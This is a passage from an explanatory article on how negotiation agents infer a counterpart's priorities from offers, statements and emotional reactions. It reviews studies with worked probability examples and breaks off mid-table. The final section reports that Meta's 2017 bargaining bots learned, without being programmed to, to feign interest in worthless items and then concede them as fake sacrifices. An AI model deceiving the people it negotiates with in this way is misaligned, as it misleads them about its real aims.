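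The 0.0160 gained from perfect knowledge is an upper limit only for agents that use their model as the test required, to pick the counterpart's favourite from a set of similar deals. The test doesn't measure what an agent could gain by using the same knowledge to decide when to concede or how hard to push.

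## Inferring priorities from conversation

Competition agents can learn from thousands of offers, but people make only a few. *Assessing Common Errors Students Make When Negotiating* (Johnson, Roediger and colleagues, 2019) compares two collections of negotiations. People bargaining with each other exchanged an average of 5.8 offers and 9.9 statements about their preferences, while people who used menus to bargain with an on-screen agent averaged 3.7 offers and 2.1 statements. An agent that negotiates with people therefore also has to learn from what they say.

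A person can state a preference, give a reason for it or answer a question about it. In the job negotiation, the employee's first three offers didn't show whether salary or remote days mattered more, because neither had changed, but the employer could have asked.

Conversation is harder to interpret than an offer. Someone who says "We like to go on runs" before a camping trip is giving a reason to want extra water without mentioning water. The agent also has to choose its next offer mid-conversation, when the other person may have said little beyond a greeting. Statements may also be false. Gratch and colleagues note that people readily share honest information about their needs, but tend to do so only if the other side reciprocates, so an agent that asks is likely to be asked in return.

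### Counting statements as well as offers

Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2015), in *Opponent Modeling for Virtual Human Negotiators*, adapted HardHeaded's counting rule to people who are dividing up items. Johnson and colleagues describe three versions of the result:

- The offer model divides the amount of an item that the counterpart claims by the amount it gives away.
- The statement model takes the number of positive statements about an item and subtracts the number of negative ones. "I like gold more than spices" counts in favour of gold, and "I like gold less than bananas" counts against it.
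- The combined model averages the two weights.

The combined model was the most accurate of the three on Nazari's records of finished negotiations. Johnson and Gratch (2020), in *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations*, built it into an agent that discussed a job offer with people. The agent estimated their priorities more accurately than a version that used only their statements, but its deals were no better. Johnson and Gratch also warn that an offer may be a compromise between what a person wants and what that person thinks the other side wants. Counting would treat the whole offer as the person's own preference.

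When there are very few offers, the counts are often tied. *An Intelligent Tutoring System's Approach for Negotiation Training* (Johnson, 2021) treats items that neither side has claimed as ones the counterpart doesn't want, to get more information from each offer. If issues are still tied, the method considers every ranking the tie allows.

### Negotiations at a campsite

These methods need someone to pick out the preference statements first. To train a program on ordinary text, researchers needed many conversations in which they knew what each person wanted. For *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) paid people online to play campsite neighbours dividing three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each participant received a random order of priority, with packages worth 5, 4 or 3 points, and thought up reasons for it from their own camping experience. The collection has 1,030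 dialogues between 846 people, and the dialogues average 11.6 messages. A tutorial beforehand encouraged participants to discuss their preferences, so they were probably more open than most negotiators.

The researchers labelled 4,615 of the messages. Speakers claimed to need an item themselves in 964 of them and said that someone else, such as a child, needed it in 409. They asked about the other person's preferences in 377, and said they could do without something in only 196. Such admissions are very useful to the other side, but a program can easily miss them. The classifiers were compared by F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best one overall scored 0.46 for these admissions and 0.75 for claims of personal need.

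In one of the dialogues, the second player valued food most, then firewood, then water. The player began by asking for firewood, and later said that water was "a little important to us too". The player then made two offers. The first exchanged all the water for all the food and left the firewood open. The second asked for all the firewood and two packages of food, leaving the partner with the water and one package of food. The table applies the counting method with Johnson's adjustment, adding up the two offers and leaving requests made as part of a trade out of the statements:

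| Item | Claimed | Given away or left open | Offer weight | Statement weight | Combined | True points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Firewood | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Water | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

The statements alone would rank food last, while the offers alone give the right order. The combined model also gives the right order, but only because the player said little. It uses both a ratio of packages and a count of sentences, which have no common scale. If the player had mentioned needing water six more times, water's combined weight would have been 3.5 and it would have ranked first, unless the designer had limited the influence of statements.

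### Ranking the issues before the talks end

According to Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems*, preference modelling usually requires a complete dialogue, which is too late for an agent that is still bargaining. Langlet and Clavel used hand-written rules to analyse unfinished dialogues. Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, instead trained a neural network to rank the issues directly from the text:

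1. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, converts each message into a list of numbers, with a tag for who wrote it.
2. A second network combines each message with the earlier ones. It has no access to later messages, so it can produce an estimate at any point in the dialogue.
3. The output is a score between 0 and 1 for each issue, and the order of the scores is the predicted order of priority.

During training, the network incurs a penalty for each pair of issues:

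penalty = max(0, 0.3 − (score of the more important issue − score of the less important one))

If the network scores two issues 0.7 and 0.5 in the right order, the penalty is 0.1, because the gap between the scores is 0.1 short of the required 0.3. If the order is wrong, the penalty is 0.5. This trains the network to rank the issues correctly and to keep their scores at least 0.3 apart.

Each campsite dialogue supplies two examples, one from each side. The researchers used 1,548 examples for training, 100 for tuning and 412 for testing, and repeated the test on five different splits of the data. For more training data, they turned the reasons participants had written before negotiating into short artificial dialogues. They also took 4,074 examples from DealOrNoDeal, the collection of dialogues behind Meta's 2017 bargaining bots. People in those dialogues divide books, hats and balls, which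 the researchers replaced with food, water and firewood. These conversations consist almost entirely of offers, so they train the network to relate offers to priorities.

The next table gives the percentage of correct predictions after the counterpart's first five messages, which are nearly all of its messages. It also gives an average over those five messages that weights the earlier ones more heavily.

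| Method or training data | Whole order, after five | Whole order, early average | Top priority, after five | Top priority, early average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.5 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| Word frequencies | 28.5 | 27.7 | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| DealOrNoDeal only | 45.2 | 37.7 | 68.1 | 61.4 |
| Campsite dialogues only | 60.1 | 46.6 | 82.0 | 69.3 |
| Campsite, reasons and DealOrNoDeal | 63.6 | 48.7 | 82.8 | 70.0 |

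Even by the end of a conversation, the best version gets the whole order wrong in more than a third of cases. Its early average is below 50%, so after the first message or two it is probably wrong more often than right. The top priority is easier to predict, and knowing it may be enough for a first trade. An agent learns faster when people get straight to the point. On the DealOrNoDeal conversations, the same version reached 63.6% after two messages.

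The extra data raised accuracy after five messages by 3.5 percentage points, about the same as the standard deviation across the five splits. Nearly all of this gain came from DealOrNoDeal. Adding only the written reasons made no difference to RoBERTa's accuracy. The extra data helped more when there were fewer campsite dialogues. With half of the dialogues, the full method did as well as RoBERTa trained on all of them without the extra data.

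On 100 dialogues, a human expert identified the whole order 75% of the time, compared with 66% for the model. The expert was one of the paper's authors, so the 75% doesn't show how well most people would do. Some dialogues contained too little information for anyone to infer the order, because the players made small talk or discussed only their favourite item. The model had more trouble than the expert with long messages that expressed preferences indirectly. It could also go wrong when a player gave up a valued item out of sympathy, because this looks like a lack of interest.

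The model was right in 68.8% of dialogues where the two players' priorities were closely aligned, but in only 60.3% of those where they differed most. Chawla and colleagues suggest that players in more competitive talks state their preferences and make offers more often. The model is therefore most accurate when the fixed-pie assumption is nearly correct, and less accurate when the players could gain more from a trade.

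### Turning a statement into a probability

A ranking doesn't show how much more one issue matters than another, or how sure the agent should be. Konishi and colleagues address both problems by adding statements to Bayesian updating. They give a language model the negotiation rules and the conversation, and instruct it to reduce what each party says to signals with two parts:

- The target is an issue, an option, or a comparison between two issues or two options.
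- The stance is "prefer" or "oppose".

"Remote days matter most to me" would become a target of remote days and a stance of "prefer". The agent then calculates how likely this signal would be under each hypothesis about the speaker's preferences. It uses Luce's choice rule, under which people choose an item with a probability proportional to its weight:

P(prefers issue x | hypothesis) = weight of x / sum of all weights

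The agent multiplies this by the likelihood of the party's latest offer, then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule as before.

A statement about priorities can repair the employer's earlier mistake in the job negotiation. Under H1 the employee has the true weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and under H2 the employer's own weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The employer overestimated the pace of concession, and so gave H1 a probability of only 0.08 after three offers. The employee now says that remote days matter most. By Luce's rule, this statement has a probability of 0.6 under H1 and 0.1 under H2, so it multiplies the odds on H1 by six.

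| Evidence | Probability of H1 | Employee's estimated utility for (low, 3, early) |
|---|---|---|
| Three offers, wrong pace | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| One statement added | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Two statements | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Three statements | 0.95 | 0.57 |

After the second statement, the employer thinks H1 is more likely. Only after the third statement does (low, 3, early) look better for the employee than the middle settlement, which has a value of 0.5.

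A direct comparison is slightly weaker evidence. If the employee says only that remote days matter more than salary, the rule is most naturally applied to those two issues, without the start date. The probability of the statement is then 0.6/0.9 under H1 and 0.1/0.7 under H2, which multiplies the odds of H1 over H2 by 4.7.

The two stances don't record how strongly a person speaks. "Remote days matter most" and "remote days would be nice" would have the same effect, because both express a preference for remote days. The camper who called water "a little important" would also count as preferring water.

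### Six parties and a sports park

Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dispute over building a sports facility. Six parties, including a developer, a union and an environmental group, had 24 rounds to settle five issues. Two parties could veto the result. Of the 720 possible deals, 21 were acceptable to at least five parties including both veto holders, and only three were acceptable to all six. The researchers ran each method 500 times, either with only the developer, who led the talks, estimating the others' preferences or with every party doing so:

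| Method | Who estimates | All six agree | At least five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and statements | everyone | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Offers and statements | leader | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Offers alone | everyone | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Offers alone | leader | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Direct guess by the language model | everyone | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Direct guess by the language model | leader | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| No explicit estimate | nobody | 0.37 | 0.76 |

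Most of the improvement over having no explicit estimate came from the offers. Adding statements raised the rate of full agreement from 0.56 to 0.62 when every party used the method, and hardly at all when only the leader did. With 500 runs each, a difference of 0.06 is about twice its standard error, so the effect is probably real but may be smaller than 0.06. Offers alone got at least five parties to agree more often, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

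The comparison may also overstate the value of statements. Konishi and colleagues set σ, the expected spread of offers around the target, to 1. If their utilities run from 0 to 1, as in the 2008 method, an offer that misses its target by 0.2 is still 98% as likely as one that hits it, compared with 14% in the job example, where σ is 0.1. With σ at 1, the agent would learn very little from offers, and a smaller σ might have made the method that uses only offers more competitive.

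The agents had more trouble settling on a workable deal than finding one. Even without explicit estimates, someone proposed a deal acceptable to enough parties in 97% of the negotiations, but only 76% ended with one. The estimates probably helped the agents recognise such a deal and return to it at the end.

In direct guessing, the language model read the negotiation and estimated each option's value to each party without Bayesian updating. The leader's average squared error was 163, compared with 159 for Bayesian updating on both offers and statements and 189 for updating on offers alone. But when every party guessed this way, the rate of full agreement was 0.32, lower than the 0.37 that the same model achieved without explicit estimates.

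Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did better because its accuracy was more even across the parties. The errors don't strongly support this, since they ranged from 99 to 217 with their method and from 96 to 238 with direct guessing. Another possible explanation is that the other five parties guessed worse than the leader, whose estimates are the only ones compared. Direct guessing did help slightly when only the leader did it. All the methods used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and a current model might guess better.

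The effect of adding statements varied by party. For the environmental group, it cut the error from 324 to 201, but direct guessing had an error of only 129. This group cared about only two of the five issues. Konishi and colleagues build their hypotheses from rankings, and the 2008 method's formula gives the top two of five issues a combined weight of only 0.6. If they used that formula, no hypothesis could describe the group correctly, however much the group said. For the mayor, adding statements raised the error from 112 to 159.

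### False and repeated statements

The method assumes that statements are truthful, so lies can mislead it. Suppose the employee in the job negotiation really has the H2 weights and concedes quickly. The employer is then right to give H1 a probability of 0.08. But if the employee falsely says twice that remote days matter most, the probability rises to 0.75, as it did when the statements were true. The employer may then accept a lower salary concession in return for remote days that the employee hardly values.

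The method also assumes that each statement is evidence independent of the other statements and of the offers. Someone who repeats in different words that remote days matter most adds little information, but the update would still raise the probability of H1 from 0.33 to 0.75. A talkative counterpart will therefore make the agent overconfident, even without lying, unless the agent counts a repeated claim only once.

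The language model's instructions make it harder to keep statements and offers separate, because they require it to consider the sequence of proposed deals as well as the conversation, and to find at least one signal for every party. The employee's first three offers all include three remote days, so the model could report a preference for remote days before the employee has said anything about them. That would raise the probability of H1 from 0.08 to 0.33 using offers that the agent has already counted. The offers also include a high salary, and a signal for salary would halve the odds on H1. The requirement to find a signal is particularly risky early on, when people may only be exchanging greetings.

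Konishi and colleagues propose that a later version could give less weight to statements that don't fit the speaker's offers. A simple way is to assume that a statement is truthful half the time and otherwise names one of the three issues at random. Its probability would then be 0.47 under H1 and 0.22 under H2, so it would multiply the odds by 2.2 instead of six. Two false statements would raise the probability of H1 from 0.08 to only 0.28, but two true ones would have the same effect, so the honest employee would find it much harder to correct the employer's mistake.

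An agent that could tell which statements to doubt wouldn't have to discount them all equally. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch studied a large collection of face-to-face negotiations and found that deceptive negotiators give off signals an algorithm could use to identify them. An agent that bargains by text would have to find such signals in the words and offers alone.

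## Inferring wants and satisfaction from emotion

People also react to proposals, with a smile, a frown, an emoticon or an angry sentence. To learn from a reaction, an agent has to recognise the emotion and infer the goal behind it. It may also try to predict how satisfied the person will be with the deal. An agent can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. It may recognise that an employee is disappointed without knowing whether salary or remote days caused it. An employee who gets most of what they want may still be dissatisfied because they had hoped for more. *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (Chawla, Clever and colleagues, 2021) cites research on buyers and sellers in which higher expectations led to lower satisfaction.

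### From a reaction to a priority

According to appraisal theories in psychology, emotions arise from the way people judge events against their goals. Two of these judgements are whether an event helps or hinders the person's goals, and who is to blame for it. The table shows how they distinguish the four emotions studied by de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*:

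| Emotion | How the person judges the event |
|---|---|
| Joy | It helps my goals |
| Sadness | It hinders my goals |
| Anger | It hinders my goals, and someone else is to blame |
| Regret | It hinders my goals, and I am to blame |

Reverse appraisal means working back from an expressed emotion to the goals that would explain it. The observer needs to know what the person is reacting to. If the employer proposes cutting remote days from three to one and the employee looks disappointed, the employee probably gives remote days a high weight.

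Suppose the employer is again choosing between H1 (the employee's true weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1) and H2 (the employer's own weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3). The cut would lower the employee's utility by 0.6 under H1 and by 0.1 under H2. If the chance of visible disappointment equals the utility lost, seeing disappointment multiplies the odds on H1 by six, the same factor as the earlier statement that remote days matter most. A calm reaction has a probability of 0.4 under H1 and 0.9 under H2, so it would lower the probability of H1 from 0.5 to 0.31.

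The evidence is weaker if the proposal changes several issues at once, if the agent misreads faces or if the employee pretends:

| Situation | Chance of apparent disappointment under H1 | Chance under H2 | Probability of H1, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only remote days are cut | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Salary also falls from medium to low | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| The agent misreads one reaction in five | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
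| An employee who isn't disappointed fakes it half the time | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

An agent can tell which issue caused a reaction by changing only one issue at a time. It has less control over pretence, since the employee can easily fake disappointment. If the employee looked disappointed at every proposal, the agent could learn nothing from the reaction.

### Reading a face in context

The same face can also mean different things. An employee who frowns at an offer may be angry or just concentrating, and one who smiles may be pleased or polite. *Knowledge-based Emotion Recognition using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a rule for combining the face with the situation:

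P(emotion | face, context) ∝ P(emotion | face) × P(emotion | context) / P(emotion)

Suppose the employee smiles after losing two remote days, and the agent is deciding between pleasure and disappointment, which it considers equally common in general. The smile alone suggests pleasure with a probability of 0.8, but the loss alone suggests disappointment with a probability of 0.9. Combined, they give disappointment a probability of 0.69.

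When observers label the emotions in faces to train or test a program, their labels may not match what the person felt. Earlier research cited in *Knowledge-based Emotion Recognition using Large Language Models* suggests that labels agree better with people's own reports when the observers know the situation.

However, an agent that uses context in this way can reason in a circle. It could assume that losing remote days is disappointing, use this assumption to interpret a smile as disappointment, and then treat the disappointment as evidence that remote days matter. To avoid counting its own assumption as evidence, the agent should compare how likely the smile itself would be under each hypothesis about the employee's weights.

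### People reading a machine's expressions

In five experiments, de Melo and colleagues tested whether people use reverse appraisal. The task was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

In the first experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds against Ethan, an animated character who defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. For some participants, Ethan showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after defecting while they cooperated. For the others, he swapped the two expressions. Participants cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first version and 24% with the second, although both versions used the same strategy and the same expressions.

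The second experiment tested whether a face conveys the same information as the judgement behind it. The researchers asked 926 people online to imagine one round with Ethan and rate, from 1 to 7, how likely he was to cooperate next. Ethan reacted with a facial expression, a written judgement such as "I like this outcome", both or neither:

| Ethan's reaction | Face | Text | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
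| Joy after mutual cooperation | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 3.70 |
| Regret after mutual cooperation | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 | 3.98 |
| Joy after exploiting the participant | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 | 2.91 |
| Regret after exploiting the participant | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 | 3.21 |

Text and facial expressions had similar effects, as reverse appraisal predicts. Expressing joy after exploiting participants had little effect, perhaps because they already expected the worst.

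The other experiments examined how Ethan's expressions led to people's decisions. In the third, 145 students played 15 rounds and said how they thought Ethan judged each outcome before they made their next move. These answers statistically accounted for the effect of his expressions on their decisions, except when he showed joy after exploiting them. The fourth experiment added anger and sadness and had 1,256 participants. The effect of Ethan's emotion on how much cooperation people expected depended on the outcome. A smile raised expectations after mutual cooperation and lowered them after mutual defection. Averaged over all outcomes, his emotion made no significant difference. The fifth, with 426 participants, replaced the faces with text and found a similar pattern.

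Ethan had no feelings, but his programmed smiles and expressions of regret nearly doubled the rate of cooperation. His expressions were easier to read than most real ones, because the researchers had checked beforehand that people recognised them. Participants also only had to infer whether Ethan meant to cooperate, which is simpler than inferring how he weighed several issues.

*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Sato, Terada and Gratch in which people could watch an AI's emotional reactions before bargaining with it. The reactions helped them work out its hidden preferences and reach agreements that were better for both sides. In a later study by some of the same researchers, people found it harder to infer preferences from an android robot's intense displays of joy than from an on-screen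 character.

### Estimating how much a partner cares about others

Machines can learn from people's expressions too. Hoegen, Stratou and Gratch trained a model to predict people's decisions in a repeated social dilemma and found that adding their emotional displays made it more accurate. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, by Terada, de Melo and colleagues, describes how an observer could combine evidence from a person's decisions and emotions.

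Their model estimates a partner's social value orientation, which is how much the partner cares about other people's outcomes compared with their own. It expresses this as an angle θ:

value of an outcome = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff

At 0° the partner cares only about their own payoff, and at 45° they care about both sides' payoffs equally. In the job negotiation, an employee at 0° prefers (high, 3, early) to (low, 3, early), because the first is worth 0.9 to them and the second 0.6. An employee at 45° prefers (low, 3, early), because the two sides' utilities add up to 1.5 for that outcome and 1.2 for the other.

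The model calculates how likely each choice and expression would be at every angle:

1. It gives each of the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma a share proportional to exp(κ × value), where κ sets how strongly differences in value matter.
2. The probability that the partner cooperates is the sum of the shares of the two outcomes in which they do so.
3. The partner's satisfaction with an outcome is its share divided by the largest share. This is also the probability of joy after mutual cooperation or after exploiting someone. The probability of regret is 1 minus satisfaction.

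Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a player who exploits the other gets 5 and leaves them with 0. With κ at 1, the results are:

| Behaviour | Probability at 0° | Probability at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Shows joy after mutual cooperation | 0.14 | 1 |
| Shows regret after exploiting the other | 0 | 0.51 |

An observer who starts with equal odds on 0° and 45° and sees the partner cooperate would give 45° a probability of 0.86. If both players cooperated and the partner then smiled, the probability would rise to 0.98.

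The zero in the table is a weakness. A partner at 0° never regrets exploiting someone, so one staged or misread look of regret would rule out that angle for good. Similarly, one such look after mutual cooperation would rule out 45°. A designer could fix this by giving every expression a small probability of error.

Terada and colleagues tested the model on data from 711 people who had each played 20 rounds with a programmed partner. The partner had a good, bad or unknown reputation, played generously or exploitatively, and showed cooperative, competitive or neutral emotions. In one game, a participant started with a bad impression of a generous partner. When the partner showed joy after two rounds of mutual cooperation, the model's estimate moved away from 0°. It moved partway back when the participant exploited the partner and the partner looked angry. By the end it settled at 41°, with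 a 69% chance that the partner would cooperate.

Across all participants, the estimated angle correlated at 0.36 with their ratings of the partner's reputation after the game, and the predicted chance of cooperation correlated at 0.42 with their own expectations. The model accounts for 13% and 18% of the variation in these judgements, respectively. These figures measure how closely the model's inferences match people's judgements, not whether those inferences are correct, because the partner was a program with no true orientation. The researchers also did not check the assumed links between orientation and emotion against what people actually feel.

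Staged emotions affected the model as well. It rated the exploitative partner as more caring when that partner showed cooperative emotions.

### Predicting satisfaction from chat

Chawla and colleagues tried to predict how satisfied people would be with a deal and how much they would like their partner. They used the campsite dialogues, after which participants had rated both from 1 to 5. Most people were fairly happy, with average ratings of 4.17 for satisfaction and 4.11 for liking.

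The researchers measured emotion in three ways. They counted emoticons, which appeared in about 15% of messages, and words from standard lists of emotional vocabulary, which appeared in nearly 60%. They also used T5, a language model that another developer had trained to classify emotions in Twitter messages. The table shows how much of the variation in people's ratings each set of information explained:

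| Information | Satisfaction | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and personality | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Also both sides' emotions, from word lists | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| Also both sides' emotions, from emoticons | 6.3% | 9.7% |
| Also the person's own emotions, from T5 | 9.5% | 15.4% |
| Also both sides' emotions, from T5 | 12.5% | 20.0% |

Emotion clearly adds information, and the results were similar when the researchers accounted for the partner's score. But even the best version of the model leaves 87.5% of the variation in satisfaction unexplained. The researchers also used complete dialogues and measured how well the model fitted them, so an agent predicting new people's satisfaction during a negotiation would probably do worse.

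Negative emotions were much more informative than positive ones. The T5 score for anger correlated at −0.22 with satisfaction and −0.30 with liking, while the score for joy correlated at only 0.01 and 0.03. People often use cheerful words in greetings and small talk, and some participants added a smiling emoticon to a strict offer.

The anger score may not measure anger alone. The words most associated with it were "cold", "no", "need", "thirsty" and "hungry", so in a negotiation about firewood, water and food, a camper who calmly explains what they need could receive a high score. People who have to insist on their needs may well be less satisfied, so the score could predict satisfaction even when the camper isn't angry. But an agent that relied on the score to detect anger might apologise to someone who wasn't angry.

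### Explaining an emotion before replying

*PRISMA* (Kajare, Priya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes out its reasoning about the other person's emotion before it replies. It names the emotion, what triggered it and how the person sees the situation. It then looks for another way to view the problem, chooses one of 12 strategies, such as active listening or positive framing, and explains the choice. In one example, it links a job candidate's confidence about a high salary to a wish for recognition and leadership, and replies by emphasising promotion. This is a form of reverse appraisal, but the system also uses its interpretation to steer the candidate away from salary. If the candidate actually wants the money, even a well-phrased reply could fail to address that.

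The researchers used ChatGPT to generate 840 dialogues about jobs and 1,648 about camping supplies, including the emotions and the reasoning. They trained Llama 2, an older open-weight language model, on part of this material. They then had it generate more explanations and trained it to favour those that led to a reply similar to the one in the data set. The training therefore rewarded replies that resembled ChatGPT's, whether or not they would have led to a better deal.

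On the job dialogues, PRISMA scored 0.842 on an automatic measure of how well it handled emotion, compared with 0.814 for the strongest alternative. Removing the steps about what triggered the emotion and how the person sees the situation lowered its score to 0.816, so those steps seem to help on this measure. Human judges rated its bargaining effectiveness at 4.36 out of 5, compared with 4.18 for the alternative, and the fairness of its outcomes at 4.30, compared with 4.12.

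These ratings are opinions about generated dialogue. The published scores don't include utilities from agreements, so they don't show whether handling emotion better improved the deals. The emotions were also scripted. Kajare and colleagues call for controlled studies with users.

### A robot that adapts to one person's face

Keskin and colleagues measured the deals reached when 66 students at a university in Türkiye each negotiated twice with a small humanoid robot about a shared holiday. Software used video of the student's face to estimate valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). In one session the robot used FaceChannel, a general model that stayed fixed. In the other it used CLIFER, which had trained on the student's face during a six-minute practice negotiation and kept adapting during the talks.

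The robot used changes in the student's expression to adjust its target utility. It added the change in valence to the change in arousal. If the sum was positive or zero, the emotional signal pushed the target up. Otherwise it pushed the target down, to keep the talks from breaking down. The signal had more effect if the student had been responding to the robot's moves, and less as the deadline approached. With responsiveness at its starting value, the largest possible signal would change the target by about 0.19 halfway through the talks.

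This rule doesn't infer what the person wants, and it can misjudge how they feel. If a student becomes angry, valence might fall by 0.3 while arousal rises by 0.5. The sum is positive, so the robot would be more likely to hold firm despite the student's growing anger.

| Result | Fixed model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's utility | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Student's utility | 0.76 | 0.75 |
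| Distance from the reference fair deal | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Student moves that were concessions | 28.1% | 37.4% |
| Rounds to agreement | 8.56 | 7.61 |

Only the robot's utility and the students' concessions changed significantly. The personalised system got the robot a slightly better deal, raising its utility by 0.022 on average (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.040), with no clear gain or loss for the student. In the first sessions alone, before any student had met the other version, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

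The study doesn't show that better recognition caused the improvement, because Keskin and colleagues had no independent measure of what the students felt. CLIFER learned from labels that FaceChannel had produced, so it could adapt to a face while repeating FaceChannel's mistakes. It also gave higher and more variable estimates of arousal, which may simply have made the robot react more strongly. The researchers could test this by giving the fixed model's estimates the same range. An analysis found no evidence that the students' extra concessions explained the robot's gain, and the robot conceded equally often in both conditions.

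Students gave the personalised version 3.44 out of 5 for considering their emotions, and the other version 3.09. They also thought the personalised version modelled their preferences more accurately, although the preference model was the same in both sessions. A person's impression of being understood is therefore a poor test of an opponent model.

Adapting to each person's face is a sensible way to handle individual differences, but cultural differences are harder. Keskin and colleagues note that a smile may signal agreement in one culture and deception in another. All their participants came from one university, so the study can't show whether the method works across cultures. The researchers also warn that a selfish agent could use signs of tiredness or frustration to press people when they are vulnerable, and recommend telling users that the system is reading their faces.

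### Warm agents in MIT's competition

An agent can also use emotional language without reading anyone's emotions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which 253 people wrote instructions for language-model negotiators. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and negotiated with every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations overall. The agents bargained over a tenancy, a job and the price of a chair. Another model, GPT-4.5, rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy.

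Warm agents reached more deals. In the tenancy and job negotiations, which involved several issues, they also earned more points on average. They earned fewer points than cold agents in negotiations that ended in a deal, but made up for it because fewer of their talks failed. For example, an agent that gets 0.55 from each deal and reaches one 80% of the time averages 0.44, while one that gets 0.65 but agrees only 60% of the time averages 0.39. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports on a later version of the study, with more than 180,000 negotiations, which also linked warmth to better results.

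The researchers measured warmth in the agents' instructions but never tested whether an agent had correctly identified its counterpart's feelings or priorities, so the competition doesn't show that warm agents understood emotion. Warm agents expressed thanks, used positive language and said "we" more often. This wording could make a counterpart more willing to agree even if the agent understood nothing about that counterpart, particularly since language models can give up value in response to emotional cues.

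Even the effect of the wording is uncertain, because the researchers did not test the same instructions with only the tone changed. People who asked for a warm agent may also have told it to compromise, which would explain both the extra deals and the lower scores in those deals.

Counterparts rated warm agents more highly, but these counterparts were also language models. In a separate part of the study, people negotiated with the agents, and their ratings correlated with the models' ratings at 0.54, so people may respond to warmth in a similar way. However, the ratings measure how an agent comes across, not how well it reads others.

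Gratch and de Melo distinguish between emotions that spread between people and emotions that provide information about what someone thinks. A warm message could help by improving the counterpart's mood or by suggesting that the agent is willing to cooperate. In both cases the counterpart interprets the message, and the agent doesn't need an opponent model.

An agent can also be warm without responding to anything its counterpart does. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) points out that AI agents can stay warm even when the other side is hostile, which people find difficult. Researchers could test whether understanding a counterpart's emotions adds anything beyond warmth by comparing two equally warm agents, one given accurate information about those emotions and the other given the same information in random order.

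## Feigned interest in Meta's 2017 bargaining bots

A negotiator can mislead an opponent model by asking for something it doesn't want. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reports that bargaining bots at Facebook, as Meta was then called, learned to do this without being programmed to. The bots asked for items that were worthless to them and later gave those items up as if making a sacrifice.

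### The game and the human dialogues

Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and must agree on who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole collection. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and at least one kind of item is worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. Both score 0 if they give up, which they may do after ten turns, or if they record different versions of the deal.

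Lewis and colleagues paid people online to play this game with each other and collected 5,808 dialogues. The messages averaged 7.6 words, and 80% of the dialogues ended in agreement.

### Imitation, self-play and planning

The researchers used the dialogues to build bots in three steps:

1. Imitation: they trained a neural network to predict each next word, given one player's items and values and the conversation so far. It learned to predict both players' words as well as the final division.
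2. Self-play: one copy of the network negotiated with another copy that stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning made the first copy's words more likely after a good score and less likely after a poor one.
3. Planning: before each message, the bot generates 10 candidates and simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each. It sends the candidate with the highest average score. The researchers call these simulations rollouts.

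In self-play, the words near the end of a conversation get the most credit for the result:

credit for a word = 0.95^(words remaining) × (score − average score so far)

If a bot scores 9 when its average is 6, its last word gets a credit of 3, and a word 20 places earlier gets 1.1.

The researchers kept the second copy fixed because the bots drifted away from human language when both were trained. They also trained the first copy on the human dialogues again after every four reinforcement learning updates. Fortune (2026) and the fact-checking site BOOM explain that the researchers only changed the program, because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. Some newspapers had wrongly reported that Facebook shut the bots down in alarm because the bots had invented their own language.

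The table shows the average scores of four versions, with the bot's score first and its counterpart's second. Failed talks count as 0.

| Version | Against the imitation bot | Deals reached | Against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 vs 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Self-play | 7.1 vs 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 vs 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 72.1% |
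| Self-play and planning | 8.3 vs 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 57.2% |

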